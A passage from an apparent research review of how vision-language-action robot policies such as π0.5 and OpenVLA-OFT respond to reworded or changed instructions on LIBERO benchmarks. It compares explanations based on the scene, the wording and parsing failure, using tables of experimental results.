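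The two shortcuts are hard to tell apart when the target moves but the instruction stays the same, because the words and the familiar scene are both associated with the target's old position. To separate them, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept LIBERO-Object scenes unchanged in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* but asked for a different object, using that object's training instruction. They recorded where the gripper first closed. A scene-driven policy should go to the usual target's position in that scene, a lookup policy to where the requested object stood in its own demonstrations, and a grounded policy to the requested object itself.

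| Policy | Runs | Place of the scene's usual target | Requested object's training place | Requested object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The gripper closed on the requested object in only 2 of 1,000 runs. Otherwise, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed the scene, while the three π models mostly moved to a place they had learned to associate with the instruction. Yet SmolVLA had resisted the misleading camera angle in the test by Gerigk and colleagues, so a model can be prone to one visual shortcut and not another.

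### Four combinations of key and required action

Chen and colleagues classify a change to the scene or instruction with two indicators. In the notation below, s and ℓ are the originals, and s′ and ℓ′ are the versions after the change:

Δ_k = 1 if k(ℓ′) ≠ k(ℓ), and 0 otherwise

Δ_a = 1 if a*(s′, ℓ′) ≠ a*(s, ℓ), and 0 otherwise

Δ_k shows whether the lookup policy selects a different demonstrated instruction, and Δ_a shows whether the robot must act differently to succeed. Here a* includes the target, the goal and their positions, but not incidental differences in movement. The table applies both measures to the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, with "turn on the stove" as the starting instruction and the word-overlap lookup as the policy.

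| Change | Δ_k | Δ_a | What the lookup policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person says "switch on the stove" | 0 | 0 | Turns on the stove and succeeds |
| The wording stays the same, but the stove and the plate trade places | 0 | 1 | Reaches for the stove's old position and fails |
| The person says "switch on the hot plate" | 1 | 0 | Puts the bowl on the plate and fails |
| The person says "put the bowl on the plate" | 1 | 1 | Puts the bowl on the plate and succeeds |

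Chen and colleagues' table includes only rewordings that keep the key the same, so it has no row for cases where the key changes but the required action doesn't. That case matters most for "hot plate", because the person still wants the stove on and only the selected task has changed.

The lookup policy can still fail when both the key and the required action change. For "put the bowl on the hot plate", the nearest instruction by word overlap is "put the bowl on the plate", even though "put the bowl on the stove" is also among the ten. The policy would therefore switch to the wrong task.

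### What each explanation predicts

The next table compares three causes of failure in a robot whose vision and movement otherwise work. With a parsing failure, the robot still handles familiar wording properly. With a wording-keyed target, it looks up what to do from the wording. With scene-driven behavior, it recognizes the scene and does the task that usually goes with it.

| Test | Parsing failure | Wording-keyed target | Scene-driven behavior |
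|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, such as "switch on the hot plate" | Acts as it does on meaningless text, or does a task that fits a misreading | Does the task of the nearest demonstrated instruction | Behaves as it did before the rewording |
| Changed instruction in demonstrated words, such as "put the bowl on the plate" | Does the requested task | Does the requested task if the objects are where they were in its demonstrations | Does the scene's usual task |
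| Changed instruction that combines familiar words in a new way, such as "put the cream cheese on the plate" | Does the requested task, if it can parse the combination | Does a similar demonstrated task, such as putting the bowl on the plate | Does the scene's usual task |
| Empty instruction | Does its default task, or nothing useful | Does one fixed task, whichever is nearest to empty text | Does the scene's usual task |
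| Canonical instruction with the target moved | Goes to the target's new position | Goes to the old position if the key selects a place, or to the new one if it selects an object | Goes to the usual position |

Replacing a word with a synonym can't by itself show whether a policy failed to parse the instruction or learned a target tied to its wording, but it helps identify behavior driven by the scene. Li and colleagues found that rewording reduced success only when a policy needed the instruction to succeed.

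In LIBERO-Goal, switching to another instruction from the demonstrations is also a weak test, because a policy that only looks up a learned behavior for each instruction should pass it. When Ide and colleagues gave models another task's instruction, every model completed the newly named task in at least 75.8% of runs and never completed the original task. This rules out behavior driven only by the scene, but the models could still be using a lookup. Tests that use new combinations of familiar words or move the objects are more informative.

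The empty instruction is most useful as a baseline. Xie and Alanwar found that policies in LIBERO-Goal fall back on one default task when the instruction is empty or gibberish. If that task is turning on the stove, a robot that did not understand "switch on the hot plate" at all would still succeed.

Some failures fit none of these columns. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) describes a robot that, after some rewordings, still chooses the right object but fails to finish the task. The causes can also combine, as they did for π0.5 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

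### Is a lookup just a poor parser?

One could describe the lookup policy as a parser with only ten possible outputs, one for each demonstrated task. If f placed "hot plate" close to "stove", the policy would select the right task. On this description, the system fails at parsing because it represents the phrase badly.

The term "parsing failure" fits less well when someone moves the stove and gives the canonical instruction. The instruction contains no unfamiliar words, but a lookup policy that selects a place still goes to the stove's old position. If this also counted as a parsing failure, the term would cover almost any wrong target.

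The fault might also lie after the part of the network that processes language. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concludes from an internal intervention that the language-processing part can preserve the correct task information and the part that produces actions can still mishandle it. Describing the whole system as bad at parsing would hide where the error occurs. Zhang and colleagues also found that π0 and π0.5 both tend to return to a moved object's old position, although only π0.5 still shows internal signs of locating the object.

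Under the lookup model, the fault lies somewhere between the instruction and the choice of task. Whether to call the result a parsing failure or a wrong goal still depends on whether the system recognizes the reworded request.

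## Experiments that reword the instruction and keep its meaning

Rewording experiments keep the scene fixed and change only the instruction, so any drop in success too large to be chance must come from the rewording. For *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,092 rewordings of the ten instructions in LIBERO-Goal, where the scene alone doesn't show which task is intended.

Some rewordings change how the instruction names an object, using an everyday synonym ("turn on the range"), a looser substitute ("put the cheese spread in the vessel") or an added description ("turn on the gas stove"). Others change how it expresses the action. Three types swap or add a word ("fire up the stove", "carefully turn on the stove"), two rebuild the sentence ("go to the stove and turn it on"), and five make the request indirectly, sometimes only by hinting ("the stove is still off"). The three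 object types, the ten action types and their 30 combinations make 43 types, with about 95 rewordings each.

Kim and colleagues ran every rewording five times on each of seven versions of five VLAs, for a total of about 143,000 runs. The last two columns of the table split the rewordings by whether they kept the object's name.

| Model | Canonical wording | All rewordings | Drop in points | Object name kept | Object name replaced |
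|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 | 89.4% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 | 88.5% | 56.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 | 80.2% | 46.1% |
| π0.5, vision-language part frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 | 50.0% | 30.2% |
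| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 | 66.2% | 29.1% |

Every model lost at least 22 points. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four suites, with four times as many tasks, made almost no difference. This is unsurprising because each extra task also came with only one fixed instruction.

### Object names and action words

Replacing the object's name lowered success more than changing the action words. In direct commands where only the object's name changed, such as "range" for "stove", average success across the seven models fell from 95% with the canonical wording to about 71%. Adding "carefully" lowered it only to about 91%. Success was lowest for questions and hints, averaging about 48%, and a hint that also replaced the object's name succeeded in only about 30% of runs.

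Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models match keywords rather than connect a word's meaning to an object. Each object has one name across the ten training instructions, so fine-tuning included no synonyms for it. Actions may be easier to recover because a robot can do only a few things with each object. But the result would look the same if the robot couldn't interpret "range".

In the version of π0.5 with a frozen vision-language part, LIBERO training changed only the part that produces movements, so it couldn't have erased the meaning of "range" from the rest of the network. If such forgetting were the main problem, freezing should have helped, but the frozen version still lost about 40% of its success when the object's name changed, compared with 37% for the ordinary version. This suggests that the weak point may be the link between words and movements. The evidence is thin,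 though, because the frozen model was much worse at the tasks to begin with, and the comparison doesn't show that it could ever interpret "range".

### Measuring how far failed runs strayed

To find out whether the robots were fumbling the right task, Kim and colleagues compared the paths of failed and successful runs. They did this separately for each model and task:

1. They took the successful runs, recorded the position of the robot's hand, reduced each path to 50 points and averaged the paths point by point.
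2. They cut every run to the length of the longest successful one and reduced it to 50 points as well.
3. They measured each run's distance from the average path with dynamic time warping, which ignores differences in speed.
4. They set the threshold at the largest distance that any successful run had reached.
5. They labeled a failed run "near" if its distance was within the threshold and "far" if it was greater.

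Dynamic time warping matches the points of two paths in order, but lets one point match several. If x_i and y_j are points on the two paths, the cost of the best match up to those points is

D(i, j) = ‖x_i − y_j‖ + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

For example, suppose one hand passes through positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 and another through 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. They follow the same route, but comparing them moment by moment gives a total difference of 3. Dynamic time warping matches the first hand's single 0 to both of the second hand's 0s, and both of the first hand's 3s to the second hand's single 3, so the distance is zero.

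Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were far failures, depending on the model. For π0.5, 26.2% of all runs were far failures and 2.4% were near failures. Kim and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, which could only move more failures into the far group.

A robot that reached for the stove's knob and just missed would usually count as near, so ordinary motor error can't explain most of the loss. The exception was the frozen version of π0.5, which had near failures in 12.5% of runs. Kim and colleagues suggest that freezing preserved some ability to identify the task while the movements remained imprecise. I think a simpler explanation is enough, that the model attempted the right task about half the time and failed those attempts at its usual rate. Its success rate under rewording was about half its rate with the canonical wording, where it failed in 21.4% of runs. Failing 21.4% of its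 attempts at the right task would produce near failures in about 10.6% of all runs, close to the 12.5% observed.

The far failures are harder to interpret. After "switch on the hot plate", a run could count as far whether the robot neatly pushed the plate to the front of the stove, waved its arm about or never moved. A motor error could also count as far if the robot missed the knob early and then drifted away. The near group could also include runs in which the robot did the wrong task. The distance uses only the hand's position, not whether the gripper is open, and some tasks, such as those that begin by picking up the bowl, share much of their route.

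Kim and colleagues call the far failures "planning-level" and conclude that the robots failed to identify the task. That may well be true of most of these failures, but failing to identify a task is different from competently pursuing another one. Checking all ten success conditions in every far run, as Jang and colleagues did for empty instructions, would show how many runs ended with the robot successfully completing a different task.

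### What the arm does

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on a real robot arm and, unusually, described how the arm moved. The task was to put an apple in a pan, and they varied the instruction while keeping the apple in place. When told "Put the apple away", the arm at first moved at random without targeting the apple. It turned toward the task only later and didn't complete it. This fits a robot without a usable target better than one with a wrong goal.

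"Put the apple away" leaves out the pan, so it isn't a rewording with the same meaning. The closer rewordings had mixed results. The robot completed the task when told "grab the apple and set it on the pan", and even "apple on pan". It failed on "Take the apple and place it onto the pan" and "Onto the pan, place the apple", scoring 0.2 out of 1 for partial progress. Similar tasks in the paper have five scoring steps, starting with getting the hand above the object, so a score of 0.2 would fit a robot that reached the apple and got no further. That would mean it had chosen the right object, but the scores come from a single task and don't show how the robot moved after each phrase.

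### Swings from a single edit

Watts and Cui looked for the smallest wording changes that affect behavior. A language model proposed sets of phrases that differed by one edit, and the researchers tested each phrase in simulation, 50 times with π0.5 or 72 times with π0, an earlier model from the same company. They chose a version of π0 already trained on several phrasings of each task.

Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's score by 56 points and π0's by 19. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the score by 44 points, although capitalization has no bearing on which can the robot should pick up. Calling an eggplant purple raised π0's score by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. If π0 didn't know the word "purple", adding it should not have helped so much on the first task. The effect of the word seems to depend on the rest of the instruction or on the scene.

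The most puzzling result comes from one LIBERO scene, where π0.5 succeeded in every run when told to "fire up the stove" but in only 6% when told to "turn on the stove". The second wording is a canonical instruction in LIBERO-Goal, but this scene is almost certainly not the one LIBERO-Goal uses. If one of LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks had a 6% success rate, the suite's average could be at most 90.6%, and Kim and colleagues measured 97.6% for what appears to be the same released model.

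"Turn on the stove" fails in the other scene but works in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, so π0.5 can connect the phrase with operating a stove. "Fire up the stove" works in the other scene, so π0.5 can also find and operate that stove. These results make a parsing failure less likely in the other scene. A target tied to the wording would explain them. The familiar phrase might trigger the movement from the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, where the stove may be in a different place, while the unfamiliar phrase leaves the robot freer to respond to what it sees. Confirming this would require checking where the arm went in the failed runs.

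### Tasks inside and outside the fine-tuning data

Watts and Cui used a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on every LIBERO suite except LIBERO-90, so they could compare the effect of wording on tasks with and without fine-tuning. They tested 426 pairs of phrases in all. On fine-tuned tasks, 44% of the pairs showed a statistically significant difference of at least 18 points, compared with 5% on the other tasks.

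Convoluted wording had a similarly uneven effect. On ten fine-tuned tasks, it reduced success from 97% to 47%. On 18 tasks from LIBERO-90, success was 52% with canonical wording and 48% with convoluted wording, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Watts and Cui suggest that the model uses language only where fine-tuning has taught it to. On that view, success on the fine-tuned tasks depends on memorized phrases, and on other tasks the robot acts mostly on what it sees.

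The researchers also searched for the phrasing that worked best. In each of three rounds, a vision-language model proposed 16 rewordings of a task, the researchers scored them in simulation, and the scores guided the next round. They then retested the winner on layouts they hadn't used to choose it. On the LIBERO-90 tasks, the best phrases raised success from 52% to 66%, so the robot can't have been ignoring the words.

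An average of 52% could also come from a mix of tasks the robot nearly always completes and tasks it nearly always fails. Convoluted wording can barely lower the success rate on tasks it already fails, so the 5% figure and the flat average may understate how much language matters outside the fine-tuned tasks. They do show that the largest losses occur where the robot has learned one particular phrase.

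The search also helps separate capability from wording. When π0 succeeds with a new phrase on the same table, its vision and movement must already have been good enough for the task. Shah and colleagues accept this kind of prompt engineering as evidence of a capability. With canonical instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks whose instructions included nouns missing from its training language than on tasks with familiar nouns. With the best phrases, the gap shrank to 3 points. Much of π0's apparent inability to do new tasks therefore came from how the instructions described them. Watts and Cui then turned such patterns into rules for rewriting instructions.

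Ordinary people don't choose the phrases that work best. Watts and Cui showed 37 respondents videos of successful runs and asked how they would tell a child, an adult and a robot to do each task. π0 succeeded in 23.0% of runs with the respondents' 392 phrases, slightly below its 24.5% with deliberately convoluted wording. It succeeded in 36.1% with the canonical instructions, but that figure is imprecise because there were only twelve such instructions.

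### Whether the meaning really stays the same

These results count as evidence about rewording only if the new instruction still identifies one task. In a scene with several objects, a general word such as "bottle" or "stand" can match more than one. The robot may then choose a reasonable object and still fail the test. For this reason, Watts and Cui removed eight of the 23 significant sets they found for π0.5. They removed a set only if the robot had done worse with the ambiguous phrase, since ambiguity doesn't explain why it would do better.

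Researchers don't always agree on which rewordings are ambiguous. Kim and colleagues told the language model that checked their rewordings to reject "dish", because it could mean either the plate or the bowl in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen. Watts and Cui, however, count the change from "plate" to "dish" among their clearest results. That change is a fair test only if the scene has a plate and no bowl.

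Kim and colleagues also asked 15 people whether each of 205 sampled rewordings would lead to the same successful behavior in the scene. A majority said yes for 204 of them, and at least 12 of the 15 agreed on 183. Most of the disputed rewordings were indirect requests. If someone asks "Is the range hot yet?", a robot that leaves the stove alone may have understood correctly. I therefore give more weight to the losses from synonyms in direct commands than to those from questions and hints.

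Li and colleagues got a much less reassuring result when one of them checked their own rewordings. A language model had approved all the rewordings, but the researcher judged that 78 of 240 (32%) changed the task. The researcher used a strict standard, under which a rewording kept the task only if a robot that did exactly what the training instruction said would also have done exactly what the rewording said. The researcher didn't know each rewording's type, but did know the hypotheses.

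On LIBERO-Goal, the original OpenVLA lost 55.8 points on rewordings judged to change the task and 31.8 on those judged equivalent. OpenVLA-OFT lost 17.3 and 8.6 points, respectively. Some of the apparent fragility was therefore a reasonable response to a different request, but a substantial loss remained without those cases.

### Why estimates differ so much

The LIBERO version of π0.5 looks either robust or fragile depending on who writes the rewordings:

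| Test | Rewordings | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Watts and Cui, ten fine-tuned tasks | Natural requests written by a vision-language model | 93.6% |
| Li and colleagues, LIBERO-Goal | New wording that keeps every object's name | 90.0% |
| Kim and colleagues, LIBERO-Goal | All 43 types, about half of which replace an object's name | 71.4% |
| Watts and Cui, ten fine-tuned tasks | Convoluted wording | 47% |

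With canonical instructions, success was 97% to 98% in each of the last three tests. The tasks also differ, since some of the suites Watts and Cui used don't require the robot to read the instruction. But the two LIBERO-Goal results use the same ten tasks, and how each test treats object names probably explains much of the gap between them. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for OpenVLA-OFT, which lost 10.4 points in their test and about 33 in LIBERO-Para.

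Changes to object names don't explain every drop. The original OpenVLA lost 36.8 points on LIBERO-Goal even though Li and colleagues kept every name. On LIBERO-Spatial, substituting individual words lowered its score by 14.8 points, typing errors and changed capitals by 28.8, and rebuilding the sentence by 48.0. A model that relied only on object names should have lost little when the sentence was rebuilt. However, the tasks in LIBERO-Spatial differ only in where the bowl is, so the arrangement of the words matters more there.

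Li and colleagues also compared the performance loss from each rewording with its similarity to the training instruction. For the original OpenVLA, more similar rewordings tended to cause smaller losses, with a correlation of 0.36 for similarity in spelling and wording and 0.47 for similarity in a language model's representation. Human judgments of whether the meaning had changed had zero correlation with the loss. A lookup policy would behave this way because it responds to an instruction's distance from the training instruction, not to its meaning.

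The pattern was weak for OpenVLA-OFT and absent for π0.5, so it may describe an older model better than VLAs in general. Each rewording also had only about eight runs, and differences between types of rewording account for part of the correlation. Even for the original OpenVLA, rewordings judged to change the task lowered performance on LIBERO-Goal more than those judged to preserve it.

Researchers also give conflicting summaries of earlier findings from LIBERO-PRO, another modified version of the benchmark. Li and colleagues say it showed that performance collapses after minimal rewording, while Watts and Cui say it showed that rewording leaves accuracy intact.

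### Differences that could be chance

A search through hundreds of phrases will find some differences by luck. Watts and Cui counted a difference as significant if a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, and they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. With 426 pairs, chance alone would produce about 21 false findings. The 5% rate outside the fine-tuned tasks is therefore about what we would expect from chance. They also required a gap of 18 points, but this doesn't help much, because with 50 runs per phrase and success near 50%, a gap already has to be about 20 points to be significant.

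A standard correction would divide the 5% limit by 426. Near 50% success, a gap would then have to reach about 39 points to be significant. The differences of 98 points for "hot plate" and 56 points for "dish" easily exceed that. π0.5's 20-point drop when "bowl" became "black bowl" would not be significant, whatever the two success rates were. The largest differences are real, but a list of every word that is significant at the uncorrected 5% limit probably includes some chance results.

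Small average effects need similar care. Li and colleagues ran the same version of OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 starting states, and the outcome differed for 4% of them. They estimate that a test of that size can't detect an effect smaller than 2.6 points. The 7.2-point loss they found for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal is larger than this and remained significant after they corrected for testing several models and suites.

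LIBERO-Para has enough runs that chance should have little effect on its averages. But it tested each rewording only five times per model, so it is better for comparing types of rewording than for finding particular phrases that cause failures.

### Instructions with stray text

Sometimes the instruction contains text that nobody meant to test. LIBERO-Plus is a set of 10,030 altered LIBERO tasks, with changes such as a new camera angle or different lighting. Ide and colleagues found that the benchmark had added its own settings to 84.7% of the instructions that models received. A request to put soup in a basket, for example, ended with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Users had already reported the problem and measured how much it reduced one model's performance.

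Ide and colleagues removed the stray text and reran ten models on the same scenes. Eight changed by at most 8.2 points. SmolVLA gained between 17.7 and 40.8 points depending on the suite, and a version of it fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus gained between 28.4 and 51.7. On the Object tasks, π0 led this fine-tuned version by 36.5 points before the text was removed and trailed it by 12.4 afterward. A failure that seemed to come from a new camera angle could therefore have come from the stray text.

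Neutral filler words lowered success about as much as the stray text did, so the numbers themselves weren't the cause. On a sample of the Object tasks, the fine-tuned version succeeded in 10.0% of runs with the stray text, 62.3% without it and 11.3% when the researchers replaced it with the same number of neutral words. Adding two neutral words to the end of an ordinary LIBERO-Object instruction lowered its success rate by 76.0 points and SmolVLA's by 31.8. On LIBERO-Goal, two neutral words lowered their success rates by 51.2 and 61.6 points, respectively. Yet both models could switch tasks in that kitchen when given another task's instruction.

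A simple lookup based on shared words would still have picked the right task after this change. If two unrelated words follow "turn on the stove", the new instruction and the original have four of their six distinct words in common. The next-closest instruction, "put the bowl on the stove", has only three of eight in common with the new one. The lookup would still pick the right task after 32 extra words, but at that length SmolVLA succeeded in only 0.4% of runs on LIBERO-Object, and the fine-tuned version succeeded in none.

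If SmolVLA cleanly completed other tasks, that would suggest the extra words lead it to select another task, while clumsy or aimless movements would suggest the words disturb the movement itself.

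## Experiments that ask for a different task in the same scene

A robot that ignores language passes every rewording test, because a rewording doesn't change what the robot has to do. Changing the instruction to ask for a different task that is possible in the same scene can expose such a robot. If it has always picked up the ketchup in a scene and is now asked for the milk, it will still pick up the ketchup.

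Researchers also know in advance which wrong task to look for, so they can score the requested task and the familiar one separately. But a failure on the new task may only mean that the robot never learned the movement. In the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, for example, the robot pushes the plate but never lifts it, so "put the plate on the cabinet" requires a new skill as well as a new target. A test is easier to interpret if it changes only which object the robot should pick up.

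### Scoring the requested task and the familiar one

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of changed instructions, LIBERO-CF, on LIBERO's existing scenes. Its 50 tasks form four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks): the target is an object that was only background in the scene's demonstrations.
- CF-Object (10 tasks): the target is a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks): the task has several steps and involves new targets.
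- CF-OOD (15 tasks): the target is an object that the model never saw during fine-tuning.

They ran each task 50 times per model. In every run, they checked whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot finished the requested task. They also checked both for the task that the scene's demonstrations had taught. A robot can touch both objects in one run, so the two contact rates can total more than 100%. The table gives averages over the four suites.

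| Model | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched familiar object | Completed familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT mostly acted as if the instruction had not changed. π0.5 did better but still completed the familiar task more than four times as often as the requested one.

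The averages combine suites with very different results. On CF-Object, no model completed the requested task in more than 5.8% of runs. On CF-Spatial, however, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of runs and completed the requested task more often than the familiar one (34.4% against 19.1%). X-VLA also completed the requested task more often than the familiar one on CF-Long (47.6% against 9.1%).

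Fang and colleagues then removed the familiar object from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same instructions again. π0.5's success on the requested task rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, π0's from 34.4% to 51.1% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 1.1% to 14.4%. So in many of the original failures, the robot had the vision and movement skills it needed. The gain is weaker evidence that it understood the words, because with fewer objects to reach for, a robot that grabbed whatever remained would also improve.

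They also fine-tuned π0.5 for a real robot arm on deliberately unbalanced data. Most scenes had 20 demonstrations of one task and one each of two others. In one scene, three identical white cups stood in a row, and the 20 demonstrations were of picking up the middle one. The robot went for the middle cup in eight of ten runs when told to pick up the left cup, and in seven of ten when told to pick up the right cup. It picked up the middle cup in all 15 of those runs, so its grasping skill was intact.

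It did much better with three soft drinks of the same shape. After 20 demonstrations with the Coke, it went for the Sprite in all ten runs when instructed to, and for the Fanta in nine of ten. So a single demonstration was enough for it to act on a brand name, but usually not on "left" or "right".

Another robot task was to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot often added the banana too. It also often started with the apple when told to place the banana first. Checking only whether the apple was on the tray would have missed the first error.

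### Changing only the object's name

LIBERO-Object allows a cleaner test because its tasks all use the same movement and the same basket. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used its ten scenes, each with six grocery items. They replaced the usual target in the instruction with each of the other five in turn, so "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" could become "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The robot could see and reach every new target, and the new instructions were familiar word for word because each item is the usual target in one of the ten scenes.

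The researchers tested two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. For each run, they recorded which object the robot made a committed approach to and whether it finished the task with that object. They repeated the test on real robots with the two VLAs, using six arrangements of six objects.

| Setting | Model | Went for requested object | Completed task with it | Went for usual object | Completed task with it |
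|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In simulation, the robots went for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs, and the real robots behaved similarly. They usually completed the task with the wrong object, so poor grasping can't explain the error. In the few simulated runs where π0.5 went for the requested object, it completed the task almost nine times out of ten.

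Familiar wording isn't enough to rule out a parsing failure. The policies succeed with "pick up the milk" in the milk's own scene, but they may do so by recognizing the scene rather than by connecting the word with the object. However, Jiang and colleagues could read the requested object's identity from the internal activations of both VLAs, so the information did at least enter the networks.

The new noun also seems to have disturbed the movement without redirecting it. With the original instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 98.2% of LIBERO-Object runs. With the changed noun, it completed the task in only about four out of five of the runs in which it went for the usual object.

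*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on another benchmark, VLABench, whose demonstrations vary the objects and prompts from scene to scene. The robot had to put a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers changed the fruit's name, for example from "pear" to "peach", π0.5 still reached for the original fruit in all ten runs. Ten runs is a small sample, since a robot that followed the new word a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

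Bhardwaj and colleagues then kept the same instruction but swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object. The robot grasped the named fruit in 3 of 18 runs and reached for its old location in the rest. In both tests, the robot mostly went to the same spot on the table, regardless of which object the instruction named or which object was there.

### A disagreement about π0.5

Zhang and colleagues ran nearly the same LIBERO-Object test as Jiang and colleagues, but their results suggest a different cause. In their runs, π0.5 mostly reached for the place where the requested object had stood in that object's demonstrations, which suggests that the instruction determined where it reached. The results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that the scene determined the target. The results of Fang and colleagues also suggest this, because π0.5 touched the familiar object in 68.8% of CF-Object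 runs.

The results may seem to conflict because the two places are close together in some scenes. A robot told to pick up the milk might then reach for the milk's old place, meet the ketchup there, and be counted as going for the ketchup. The studies may also have used different fine-tuned versions of π0.5. Recording both the place and the object the robot reaches for in every run would show whether the results really conflict. So far, the studies have all found that π0.5 rarely picks up the requested object, but their results differ on whether the words or the scene mislead it.

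### What π0.5 did in 381 runs

The measurements described so far track one or two candidate objects. Chen and colleagues instead had a person watch 381 runs of π0.5 in altered LIBERO tasks and compare each run with the original task, the altered task and the other demonstrated tasks. The person chose among seven labels, which fall into five groups.

| What the robot did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
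| Clearly or approximately followed the original task | 200 | 52.5% |
| Carried out another demonstrated task | 59 | 15.5% |
| Combined parts of different tasks | 5 | 1.3% |
| Did what the change required, exactly or approximately | 101 | 26.5% |
| Collapsed, with no coherent familiar movement | 16 | 4.2% |

The robot followed familiar behavior in the first three groups, which make up 69% of the runs, and collapsed in only 4% of runs. For reworded instructions, Kim and colleagues could tell that a failed run had strayed from the usual path but not what the robot was doing. These labels describe what it was doing when the task changed.

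Such labels depend on judgment, so a second person independently labeled 117 of the runs. The two agreed on whether the robot had followed familiar behavior in 90.6% of them. Some of this agreement would occur by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person used each label. Kappa was 0.78, which implies that p_e was about 58%. With all seven labels, agreement was 73.5% and kappa was 0.61, so the broad groups are more reliable than the individual labels.

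Chen and colleagues also checked the labels by computer. For LIBERO-Goal runs labeled as the original task or another demonstrated task, they compared the paths of the hand and objects with those in the demonstrations. In 87 of 99 runs, the closest demonstration was of the task the person had named.

The 69% figure understates how often changed instructions led to familiar behavior, because it combines several kinds of test. In 69 of the 381 runs, the researchers moved objects but kept the instruction the same. In another 60, they changed the description of where a bowl was, so the familiar movement could still be correct. Of the remaining 252 runs, 216 (86%) showed familiar behavior, 26 (10%) met the new instruction or came close, and 10 (4%) collapsed.

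In LIBERO-Goal, the outcome depended on which part of the instruction changed:

| Change to the instruction | Runs | Original task | Another demonstrated task | New task | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| New object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| New destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Two or more changes | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |

When the researchers changed several parts of the instruction at once, π0.5 switched to another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 runs. The scene looked the same, so π0.5 was not simply ignoring the words. The lookup model predicts these switches, because a large enough change to an instruction can bring it closer to another demonstrated instruction.

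This also fits Ide and colleagues' finding that models usually succeed in this kitchen when given another task's exact instruction. The models can switch among the ten demonstrated tasks but rarely manage a new one. The 15 runs that did the new task don't fit a strict lookup, unless the new instruction happened to match another of the ten.

The same 381 tests gave similar results with GR00T N1.7, whose action-producing part shares no component with π0.5's. GR00T followed familiar behavior in 73.2% of runs, did what the change required in 13.6% and collapsed in 13.1%. The collapses were mostly in LIBERO-Goal, where they made up 27.5% of runs. Capability failure therefore accounts for a larger share of GR00T's errors than of π0.5's.

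### Following the wrong object

A robot that repeats a familiar task could be replaying a memorized movement without using visual input. Chen and colleagues tested this in LIBERO-Object by changing the scene and keeping the canonical instruction.

When the target was moved 10 centimeters, π0.5 adjusted and did the task, exactly or approximately, in 25 of 30 runs. When the target and another object were swapped, it kept its original behavior in 25 of 30 runs. In all nine runs that combined the two changes, it followed the wrong object to its shifted position.

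A blind replay would have missed the shifted object, so the robot must have used its camera images to guide its hand. The same images showed the object named in the instruction, but the robot didn't use them to find it.

Under the definition by Langosco and colleagues, the behavior would be a capability failure if it were a memorized movement. These runs weaken the case for that description and favor one with a goal, such as "pick up whatever is near the usual place". But a memorized movement combined with a mechanism that steers the hand toward the nearest object would predict the same behavior.

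The instruction was also the canonical one, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the wrong choice. But nine runs at a single distance don't show how far the robot would follow an object. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 tends to return to a moved object's old position, so it may follow only small shifts.

### Instructions that never reached the robot

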